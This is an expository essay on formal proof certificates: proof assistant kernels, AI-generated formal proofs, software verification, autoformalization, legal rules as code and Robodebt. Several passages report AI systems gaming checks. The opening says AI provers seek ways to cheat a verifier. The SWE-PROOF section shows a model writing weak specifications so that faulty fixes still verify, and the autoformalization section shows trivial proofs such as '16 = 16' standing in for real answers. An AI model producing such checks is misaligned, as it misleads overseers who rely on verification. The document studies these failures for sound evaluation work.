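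Soundness has to hold against provers that look for ways to cheat, and AI models are now good at looking for them. A small kernel helps because people and models can examine it thoroughly, and because mistakes elsewhere in the system cannot make a false proof pass. Several kernels help because a false proof has to get past all of them. The chance of that isn't just the product of each kernel's chance of failing, because two kernels may be built on the same mistaken idea, and an attacker can search for a separate flaw in each, as Kumar did. After the July flaw, Lean's developers said they would invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

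Formal proofs are also easier to recheck when someone discovers a flaw in the checker. OpenAI's August release specified Lean 4.32.0, which was older than the July fix. That doesn't mean any of its proofs exploited the flaw, and anyone can find out by running the same files through a corrected kernel. By contrast, if a human referee turned out to have been careless, somebody would have to reread the papers.

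### What the certificates cost

Certificates from AI systems can be enormous. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof requires very little mathematical ability, but most people don't own a suitable computer and have to trust someone who does.

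Producing a certificate took less time than these sizes suggest. *From Solvers to Research (2026)* reports that OpenAI's agents generated about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) over 88 hours to prove the Navier–Stokes result. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, which added about 19 percent to the time, compared with a roughly tenfold increase for the model checker iSMC. OpenAI said that running its models for the August results cost less than $2,000 per problem, but did not say how many other problems they had tried and failed to solve.

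Incomplete coverage is another drawback. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* mentions the OpenMath project, which had complete Lean proofs for 84 of the 175 statements in a textbook on numerical methods. People who wanted to rely only on certified results would have to do without the other 91 statements, although nothing suggests that those statements are wrong.

### Proofs that nobody has read

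In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read it, questioned it, simplified it, taught it and used it. They thought the long, unreadable proofs used in formal verification of computer programs would never go through this process and so would never earn the same trust.

The hardest test of this argument came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code, without a paper.

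A day later, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* that they vouched for both the statement and the proof. According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), more than 175,000 modules of the code had passed formal checks, including some by two independent verifiers. A widely shared claim that the code did not prove the hypothesis did not persuade experts, as Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*.

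Experts therefore accepted a proof that nobody could have read in full. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described still applied, but to Lean's kernel and Mathlib's definitions, which many people had read, questioned and used over the years. This scrutiny covered the definition of the zeta function, the central object in the hypothesis, which is probably one reason the experts could vouch for the statement so quickly. The Connes result, by contrast, came with 22 new definitions.

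The argument about understanding is harder to answer. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He argues that mathematicians normally accept a result by trying to refute it and finding out why they can't, which also improves their intuitions. A certificate gives them the conclusion without that experience.

People can still study a proof after a computer has checked it, and several teams have begun to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki list papers that reuse the method behind one of the August results to build new kinds of groups. Another paper strengthens the August result on the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location. OpenAI had proved that it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance is within a certain factor of the smallest. In 1,000 dimensions, that factor was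 only about 1.02, and the new paper raises it to nearly 2.4. The stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, so it also supports OpenAI's conclusion independently of the Lean proof and its 40 local definitions.

*A Note on the OpenAI Construction of Counterexamples (2026)* explains OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Irving Kaplansky. OpenAI's construction worked only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the note extends it to arithmetic modulo any prime number. The note's author used AI to develop the extensions and review drafts, but does not count the AI reviews as independent certification.

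## Certificates for software and everyday reasoning

A famous conjecture usually has an agreed statement long before anyone proves it, but most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do. Their users know roughly what they want, and somebody has to turn that into a specification before anyone can prove that the program meets it. Computer scientists at first avoided this problem by proving only that a program would do no damage, whether or not it did its job.

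### Programs that carry their own proofs

Operating systems sometimes have to run untrusted code. For example, an application may need only some of the packets that arrive from a network, and the fastest way to select them is to run the application's own filter inside the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the machine (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Faulty code there could overwrite other programs' data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the supplier attach a formal proof that the code obeys a published safety rule. They called this *proof-carrying code*, and Necula developed the theory further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

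One of their examples is a table in the kernel's memory. Each entry has a tag and a piece of data. A program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a supplier submits a program that reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise adds 1 to the data.

1. The operating system works backwards through the program's instructions and derives a condition under which every memory access obeys the rule. This program changes the data only after finding a non-zero tag, so the condition is "if the tag isn't zero, changing the data is allowed".
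2. The supplier has already derived the same condition and attached a proof of it. The proof is very short here, because the condition is part of the rule.
3. A small checker confirms that the proof is valid and that it proves the condition from step 1. The program then runs at full speed with no further checks.

If the supplier leaves out the test of the tag, the operating system derives a stronger condition, that changing the data is always allowed. This condition doesn't follow from the rule, so the supplier can't prove it. Code that someone alters on its way to the user must also come with a valid proof of its own safety, so nobody needs to know who wrote the program.

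Necula and Lee's prototype took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check a packet filter, and had to check each filter only once. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in a widely used interpreted language that checked each memory access as it happened. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system whose users must trust only the definition of safety and a C program small enough to examine in machine language.

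These proofs establish only safety, so a filter that throws away every packet would pass. Even safety was hard to prove for larger programs. The packet filters contained no loops, but to prove something about a loop, the supplier needs a statement that stays true every time the loop repeats, and finding one can be very difficult. Necula doubted that this way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped compilers could produce them instead.

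### What a full proof cost before AI

The usual benchmark for proving that a program does its whole job is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. By 2009, its developers had proved that its C code always behaves as specified, given some assumptions about the hardware and a few other parts. Klein and colleagues (2014) break down the effort in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

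| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse | 9 |
| Proving seL4 itself correct | 11 |

The whole project cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team could write and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years using the same methods, about twice the effort that a standard cost model predicts for an unverified one. According to microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), people wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand for 8,500 lines of code.

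Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144, many of them typing mistakes or misreadings of the design. The verified kernel was slower than the fastest unverified version, taking 227 processor cycles to deliver a message compared with 188, because the team had not verified every optimisation.

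Changes to the kernel could also take a lot of work. A local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. But one new feature, which affected less than 5 percent of the code, took about a person-year because it broke assumptions that the proofs relied on throughout the kernel.

The length of a proof can depend more on the size of the specification than on the size of the program. microkerneldude cites research in which proof length grew with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling the specification would roughly quadruple the proof. The post gives the example of a program that must sort the list 3, 1, 3. If the specification requires only three numbers in increasing order, a program that returns 0, 1, 2 satisfies it. Requiring every number in the output to appear in the input rules that out, but still allows 1, 1, 3. A full specification must also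 require each number to appear as often as it does in the input. Each addition makes the proof longer even if the program stays the same, so a supplier can save a lot of work by guaranteeing less.

### How AI has changed the cost

In April 2025, microkerneldude did not expect anyone to verify a system like seL4 at much lower cost soon. AI has since taken over much of the work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and can prove up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. Proving these theorems is easier than verifying a new kernel, because the seL4 team had already worked out which theorems the full proof needed.

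Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify new security software, including encryption and TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects many web connections. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervising the agents took roughly 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand. At that rate, the seL4 proof, which took 11 person-years, would take three to seven person-months.

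That calculation is too generous because, for most of their code, Philipp's agents proved only that the program would not fail while running, for instance by dividing by zero. They proved that the code computes the right results only for selected parts. The prover also missed some defects, which Philipp resolved using tests with known answers, trials with other software or human review.

AI may help even more with keeping proofs up to date. The software consultancy Tweag (2026) calls this one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs, because a small change to a program can affect many of them. Tweag was impressed by how well language models handled edits spread across a project.

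Regulators have begun to recognise such proofs. A draft European standard for operating systems now lists formal verification as a way to establish that a system is correct and protects its users' data, according to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026). Earlier drafts would still have required the maker of a verified system to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

### Real software issues with machine-checked fixes

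Most everyday programming starts with a request in ordinary language. To test whether proofs can help with such requests, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (*SWE-PROOF*, 2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The projects' developers had already fixed each issue, and hidden tests were available for judging new attempts.

AI agents wrote each specification with access to the developers' fix and the tests. They then translated the fix into a language that a verification system could handle and proved that it met the specification. The original faulty code had to fail the same check. Where the fix called existing functions, the agents could use axioms to describe what those functions do, and they tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

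Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges in the table cover three verification systems, and the two columns come from separate runs.

| What the model had to work with | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and verification |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | not tested |
| The issue and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
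| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% | not tested |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

Giving the model a correct specification helped a great deal, only partly because it showed the model where to look. Having the model write its own specification did not help.

Passing the hidden tests did not prove that a fix was good either. When AI auditors searched for inputs on which the model's unaided fixes behaved differently from the developers', the success rate fell from 85.0 to 58.2 percent, so the auditors overturned nearly a third of the fixes that had passed. (Ma and colleagues report 26.8 percent, which is the drop as a share of all 500 issues.) Some of the differences in behavior may be harmless, because a short description of a problem often leaves part of the solution open.

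### A valid proof of a bad fix

One of the issues came from Django, a framework for building websites, which has a form in which visitors choose a day, month and year. A visitor could crash the page by sending the year 1234567821345678, because Python raises an "overflow" error for numbers that large. The existing code handled only the error Python raises for impossible dates such as 31 February.

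The model made the existing code handle both errors the same way, which stopped the crash. It then wrote a specification requiring the form to return the date in the usual format if Python accepted it, and a fallback if Python rejected it for any reason. The verifier accepted the proof on the first attempt, after 25 seconds.

| Date entered | Developers' fix returns | Model's fix returns | Outcome in the model's specification |
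|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2017 | the date in the usual format | the date in the usual format | accepted |
| 31 February 2017 | 2017-2-31 | 2017-2-31 | fallback |
| 1 January 1234567821345678 | 0-0-0 | 1234567821345678-1-1 | fallback |

The developers wanted oversized dates to become "0-0-0", which the form would reject with an error message. The model's fix instead passed on the visitor's enormous year as if it might be a real date, and it failed the hidden tests. The model's specification could not expose the mistake because it accepted both "0-0-0" and "1234567821345678-1-1" as the fallback, though it would have ruled out the original code, which crashed. The proof was correct, so a more careful one would not have helped.

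In the run that included this attempt, the model resolved 431 of the 500 issues, and 429 of those fixes came with a valid proof. All 69 of the fixes that failed also came with a valid proof, so someone who learned that a fix had passed verification would have learned nothing about whether it worked. The verifier may have been perfectly sound about the specifications, but the model chose the claim as well as the proof, whereas a person who checks the factors of 8051 chooses the claim themselves.

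Ma and colleagues also tested specification writing separately, with three AI auditors judging each result. Between 46 and 61 percent of the specifications passed, depending on the verification system. By far the most common fault was covering only part of what the issue required. When the model wrote another specification for the Django issue, it again treated the two errors alike, and all three auditors identified "0-0-0" as missing. But the auditors had seen the developers' fix, and someone with a new problem would have to notice the missing case without one.

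According to Ma and colleagues, only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. Given a correct specification in structured English, 97.8 percent of the model's fixes passed the tests, but only 80.0 percent also survived the auditors' search for any difference from the developers' fix. With formal specifications, verification lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The two checks are not equivalent, though, because verification covers only what the specification mentions. Verification also left the success rate almost unchanged when the model wrote its own formal specifications, even though the auditors judged more than half of them faulty.

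A specification of a function's results can't describe some changes to code. Ma and colleagues tried their method on 266 larger tasks and succeeded with all three verification systems on 242. In 22 of the other 24, the developers had mostly renamed or moved code, or made other changes of this kind. The 242 successes depended on having the developers' solutions to work from.

### Translating mathematics word problems

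Competition mathematics problems are much more precise than most everyday questions, so they should be a fairly easy test of *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used autoformalization to check answers to 378 short problems. A small language model solved each problem 32 times, and the researchers grouped the solutions by final answer. For each of the most common answers, a second small model tried to translate the problem and that answer into a Lean statement, which standard tools then tried to prove.

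Of 1,403 groups of answers, 411 led to a well-formed Lean statement and 140 to a proof. In 28 percent of the problems, at least one answer had a proof. A missing proof was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong. For example, the system could not produce a valid Lean statement for a problem about a product of cosines, although most solutions gave the correct answer, 1/16.

A proof was not always good evidence that an answer was right. Bourigault and colleagues automatically sorted the 314 proved statements from the 140 groups, and checked a sample of 45 examples by hand to see whether the Lean statements expressed the original problems.

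| Automatic label | Share of the 314 | Example | What the manual check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine calculation | 40.1% | 2 × 2003 − 1 = 4005, for the 2003rd odd number | 6 of 6 expressed the problem |
| Other true statement | 33.4% | some number is greater than 125 and equals 129 | 0 of 6 expressed the problem |
| Trivial | 22.9% | 16 = 16 | none expressed the problem |
| Spurious | 2.5% | 3/20 = 0.15 | the labels were wrong, as the statements were true |

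The statement about 129 shows that a proof can succeed without solving the original problem. The correct answer was 129, but the Lean statement left out the condition that made it correct, so the same statement with 130 would have been equally provable. Bourigault and colleagues added the true calculations to the statements wrongly labelled spurious and estimated that about 43 percent of all the proved statements expressed the problems they were meant to formalize.

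That estimate is very rough, because one person did the checking and the sample was only six statements. Even if 39 percent of the "other true statements" had expressed their problems, a random sample of six would include no such statements about 5 percent of the time.

### Coverage, accuracy and statement fidelity

These results involve three different measures. *Coverage*, the share of problems for which the system proves any answer, was 28 percent. *Accuracy*, the share of proved answers that are correct, was about 86 percent. *Statement fidelity* was estimated at 43 percent. An answer can be correct even if its proof is irrelevant, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the proofs support the answers.

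Much of the accuracy seems to come from agreement among the 32 solutions. The most common answer with a proof was correct 96 percent of the time when answers with proofs accounted for at least three-quarters of the solutions, but only 20 percent of the time when they accounted for less than a quarter. One problem asked for the side of a triangle, and the correct answer was 16√3. The only answer with a proof was 16, which came from 3 percent of the solutions and had the proof "16 = 16".

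Bourigault and colleagues therefore tried accepting a proved answer only if the proofs covered enough of the solutions and no popular alternative answer remained unproved. In the trials where they could certify a limit on the error rate, this rule accepted answers to 21 percent of problems, and about 93 percent of the accepted answers were right. A simpler rule, which ignored Lean and accepted an answer whenever enough of the solutions agreed on it, accepted answers to 89 percent of problems, and about 97 percent of those were right. The formal proofs made the system more selective without making it more accurate.

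A translation model trained for theorem proving raised coverage from 28 to 79 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 86 percent. Under the stricter acceptance rule, the system accepted about 48 percent of problems and got 98 percent of those right. A larger version of the same model covered only 64 percent. Bourigault and colleagues didn't repeat the manual check, so nobody knows whether the extra proofs were more faithful. All these models were small, and today's best models would probably translate many more problems. Higher coverage alone would not be enough, because a model can get a proof for every answer by writing trivial statements such as "16 = 16".

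### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plans for certificates apply them to the effects of AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three parts:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
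- **A verifier:** a procedure that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose earlier proposal for provably safe systems had a similar aim, are among the co-authors.

Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls a water tank and its inlet valve, and the specification requires that the tank never overflow. When an alarm sounds, the tank has room for another 100 litres, and the valve always closes within 5 seconds. If the inflow in the world model is never more than 10 litres per second, at most 50 more litres can enter, so the tank is safe. The proof doesn't depend on the exact flow. But if a broken regulator lets in 30 litres per second, 150 litres can enter and the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid in that case, but it assumes a lower inflow than the real tank has.

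A proof about a model can therefore give only a conditional guarantee about the world. Suppose it shows that the chance of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is δ. Then:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the limit on the chance of harm in the real world is slightly more than one in a hundred. Making the proof stronger would hardly lower that limit. People would have to reduce δ by observing and testing the real system, which a proof checker can't do.

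Even computers, which engineers build to follow exact rules, don't fully match their mathematical models. The seL4 team also proved that the kernel can keep one program's information secret from another. The models behind that proof left out time and included little detail about the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. A program might therefore learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Klein and colleagues acknowledged such leaks but still found the proof useful because it ruled out whole classes of attack, and reviewers could use its stated assumptions to decide where to look for the rest.

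In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected more broadly that people can prove strong results about mathematical models but not about the physical world. Dickson argued that nobody can describe something as complicated as the human body accurately enough for the more ambitious proposals. Users also couldn't rely on a certificate alone, because they would have to inspect the physical system to see whether it matched the model.

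Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on the world model. They don't require the model to be exact, and it can include uncertainty, as the tank model does by allowing any flow up to 10 litres per second. An operator can also monitor the system and switch to a safer mode when events depart from the model, but only if there is still time to act. At 30 litres per second, the tank overflows after a little more than 3 seconds, so a monitor that closes the same valve may act too late.

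These replies are fairly convincing for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics. They are much less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody has a reliable model of how those people will respond or an agreed definition of harm. A cautious model that allowed for every plausible response might also make it impossible to prove any useful advice safe.

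Later work has focused on narrower applications. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach for uses such as managing electricity grids. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as Philipp's project shows, but connecting them to the real world remains difficult. In a keynote at the seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan pointed out that a system can be unpredictable even when each of its components behaves exactly as its developers proved.

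Software developers can at least easily test whether a translation matches the real code. Ma and colleagues compared each translated fix with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. Grid operators can test a model against past records and in small trials, but they can't repeatedly cause real blackouts to find out where it fails.

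## How much of a public decision can be checked

Tax and benefit laws already specify in detail what each person owes or receives, and computers apply them millions of times a year. If programmers translate such a law into code faithfully, a citizen can check a tax bill much as anyone can check the factors of 8051 by multiplying them. Other public decisions, such as where to build a flood barrier, also depend on forecasts and on views about what matters most.

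### Tax and benefit laws as code

Laws are awkward to program because they usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later. Under Section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home pay no tax on up to $250,000 of the profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the past five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly if both spouses lived there long enough and meet some other conditions. Otherwise, their limit is the sum of what each could claim alone.

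*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language with the same structure. The code for each paragraph of the law is written next to that paragraph's text, and later paragraphs can override earlier ones. If two exceptions conflict and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of choosing between them.

Suppose a couple makes a profit of $400,000 on a home they both own, but one of them has lived there for only a year. The higher limit doesn't apply, so one spouse can claim $250,000 and the other nothing, leaving $150,000 taxable. Catala can print a log that links each step of the calculation to the provision behind it. The couple could see which condition they had failed, and a court could go straight to the disputed paragraph. If the agency had recorded the wrong moving date, the couple could run the calculation again with the right one.

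Writing a law as code can also reveal mistakes in existing software. Merigoux and a team of lawyers and programmers encoded the French family benefits, governed by 27 articles of the social security code, in about 1,500 lines. They found that OpenFisca, an open-source program that calculates French benefits, wrongly applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers fixed the error.

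The French tax code is much larger, at about 3,500 pages according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). The tax authority calculated income tax with a 1990 system that included 80,000 lines of code in a language only a handful of experts could read. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes Mlang, a set of tools that can run the same tax rules in a modern language. Its developers validated it against the authority's private tests, and the authority has been moving its production system to it. Catala, which starts from the law itself, is at an earlier stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the tax authority and one with the family benefits fund.

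Citizens can check a program only if they can see it. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reconstructs the source code that calculates French housing benefits, because the researchers could not get the original, and draws on interviews with the officials who write the rules. It finds that programmers had simplified some rules and hidden others without anyone noticing.

Even when the code is public, somebody has to confirm that it matches the law. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students a short introduction to Catala and showed them code for part of Section 121, in which a "less than or equal to" sign had become "greater than or equal to". Seven students said they could certify the code, but only two of them spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging because the students had never programmed before, but a reviewer who misses such an error could leave citizens with the wrong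 tax bill.

### One law, several programs

A law can be clear in every sentence and still allow more than one result. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) programmed the rules Italy uses to turn votes into seats. One step distributes each party's seats among 27 constituencies and excludes parties that have already reached their national total. The law doesn't specify whether officials should finish one constituency before starting the next.

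Coppola ran the program on the votes from the 2022 election. The reading that officials use matched the official winner in 389 of 391 seats. Working through the constituencies one at a time, in the order of the official worksheets, replaced four deputies with four others. Reversing that order replaced six more. A proof checker could certify any of these results as the correct output of its program. Coppola notes that a court might not accept a reading even if it makes sense as an algorithm.

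Programmers can disagree much more widely. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 percent matched in meaning.

AI models disagree too, but a program can find the cases where they differ. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for facts that would lead two versions to different verdicts. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans police from using AI to sort people by race from biometric data, a question that also divides legal commentators. The search can't settle the question, but it lets legislators see the ambiguity before someone's case depends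 on it.

Legal rules written as programs can also be tested against records of past decisions. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. The program's answers matched 89 percent of 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. One clause, which let companies keep their old status until March 2018, has two plausible readings. They gave different answers in 189 cases, and the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130. This is evidence of how companies applied the clause, but only a court could settle what it means. Bae warns that researchers who grade a program against their own reading of the law can overestimate how well it works.

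### Words that call for judgment

Legislators often choose words such as "reasonable" so that officials and courts can deal with situations nobody foresaw. Replacing such a word with a number would make the law easier to check but would also change it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who argue that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that provisions requiring judgment need a human decision-maker.

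A program can still handle the rest of the law. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) wrote a Catala program for a Dutch rule that lets an insolvency practitioner undo deals that harm a bankrupt company's creditors. For example, a director might sell the company car to himself a few months before the bankruptcy. The program works out whether the sale falls within the year before bankruptcy, when the law may presume that the director knew it would hurt creditors. It takes as input yes-or-no answers on whether the sale harmed creditors and whether the people involved should have known.

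Boven and colleagues used AI models to supply these answers by comparing each case with past judgments. On ten test cases, the system handled most of the criteria reasonably well but struggled with what people knew or should have known. The program's output is therefore conditional: if the director should have known, the practitioner can undo the sale. The AI can be wrong about whether the director should have known even when the law's logic is right.

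The meaning of an open term can also shift in practice. German health insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast that it will perform enough of a certain procedure if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that among hospital sites below the numerical minimum, the share still entitled to perform the procedure rose from 34 to 64 percent over four years of decisions. No single fixed number in place of that phrase could have matched the insurers' decisions throughout that period.

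### Proving that an agency followed its rule

Publishing a rule doesn't prove that officials used it, and some rules have to stay secret. If a tax authority revealed exactly how it picks returns to audit, cheats could avoid the triggers. But a taxpayer facing an audit may wonder whether an official singled them out. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes using cryptography to show that an agency applied the same rule to everyone.

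The method relies on two tools. A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope: the agency publishes a string of characters that fixes the rule without revealing it. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces people that a claim is true without telling them anything else. For audits, the process could work like this:

1. Before the tax returns arrive, the authority publishes a commitment to its selection rule.
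2. It publishes a commitment to the data from each return, which the taxpayer can compare with what they submitted.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produced its decision.

The authority can't change the rule afterwards to justify auditing an enemy. If a court later orders it to reveal the rule, the court can check the rule against the original commitment. When a decision involves chance, as in the US visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues discuss, the agency must also prove that it didn't choose the random numbers to suit itself. One way is to combine a number it committed to earlier with one drawn in public.

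*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these tools to court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove that they had behaved consistently, and compute overall statistics without exposing individual investigations.

Kroll and colleagues call the property they want to prove *procedural regularity*, and they stress that it doesn't make a rule good policy. A tax authority could commit to an unfair rule and then prove that it had applied that rule to everyone. It could also prove that the rule never uses a person's race. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. If postcodes are closely linked to race, a rule based on postcodes can have much the same effect as one based on race.

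### Checking AI answers against written policies

Companies can already buy automated checks of whether a chatbot's answers agree with a written policy. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells one in several US and European regions. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a customer uploads a document, such as a parental leave policy, and the system turns it into logical rules. Language models then translate each chatbot answer into the same logical terms, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

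Suppose employees qualify for leave after 12 months, and a chatbot tells an employee who has worked for 8 months that they qualify. If the translation is right, the solver can prove that the answer contradicts the policy. If the translation turns 8 months into 18, it will find no contradiction. The system only reports problems, so the customer has to decide whether to block the answer.

AWS advertises that its Automated Reasoning checks detect correct responses with up to 99 percent accuracy (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025), but customers also need to know how often wrong answers pass. AWS now links each rule to its source document to help people review the rules (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026).

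A rule can match the document and still leave out something important. AWS gives the example of a student who plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The check might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a consistent calculation can do when its premise is wrong. The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the government often had only their income for the whole year. It therefore used *income averaging*, which spread the year's income evenly over all 26 fortnights.

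Suppose a student received benefits for 13 fortnights without earning anything, then worked for the other 13 and earned $2,000 in each. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight, so this student was paid correctly. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight. By that calculation, the student should have received $400 less in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and owes $5,200.

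This example simplifies the benefit rule, but the mistake is the one that was actually made. An expert who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that the method assumed steady earnings all year, which is especially unlikely for students.

Anyone could repeat the student's calculation and get $5,200. The annual income is correct, and the department could have used a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied the same formula to everyone. A program based on the benefit law itself would have been more useful, because it could not have calculated a debt without the student's income for each fortnight.

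The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet gave ministers little chance to notice this. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, it didn't disclose that the scheme would use averaging to decide what people were entitled to, or mention any legal obstacle.

A check protects people only if someone has the power to stop a decision that fails it, and uses that power. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that an independent tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the Robodebt scheme carried on. The government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone in November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. By then the government had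 wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

Many of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) concern the premises of automated decisions. The report recommends that new proposals state whether they need a change in the law and that officials document the basis for their assumptions. It also recommends that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed.

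### Taking one decision apart

Suppose a flood agency can afford to protect only one of two sites, at the same cost. Site A has 1,000 homes and a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Site B has 300 homes and a 3 percent chance. A flood causes $100,000 of damage per home, and a barrier would prevent all of it. The average yearly damage that each barrier would prevent is:

- **Site A:** 1,000 × 1% × $100,000 = $1.0 million
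- **Site B:** 300 × 3% × $100,000 = $0.9 million

The agency should therefore protect A if it wants to prevent the most damage. But if the yearly risk at B is 3.5 percent, B's total rises to $1.05 million and the agency should protect B. A proof checker could certify both calculations, because both are correct. The decision depends on several kinds of claim, and each needs a different kind of check.

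| Claim | Kind | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1% × $100,000 is $1.0 million | Arithmetic | Proof |
| The agency's rule is to prevent the most damage, so it must choose A | Rule compliance | Proof, if the rule is precise and the other inputs are settled |
| Site A has 1,000 homes | Recorded fact | Audit |
| Site B has a 3% chance of flooding each year | Forecast | Scoring against later floods |
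| Preventing the most damage in dollars is the right aim | Value | None that would settle it |

An audit of the homes could be small. If 100 of the 1,000 addresses at site A didn't exist, its total would fall to $0.9 million and its lead would disappear. Inspectors who visited 30 random addresses would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that didn't exist.

The forecast is much harder to check. A century of records would contain 3 floods on average if the yearly risk at B were 3 percent, and 3.5 if it were 3.5 percent. Ten years without a flood would be only about 1.05 times as likely at 3 percent as at 3.5 percent. To estimate the risk to within half a percentage point with about 95 percent confidence, the agency would need roughly 4,700 years of records, and the climate would have to stay the same throughout.

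Scoring works better for forecasters than for single forecasts. If a team gives many sites a 3 percent yearly risk, about 3 percent of them should flood in an average year. Neighbouring sites often flood together, so the team needs a record that covers many regions and years. A good record is a reason to trust the team's figure for B, but it could still be wrong.

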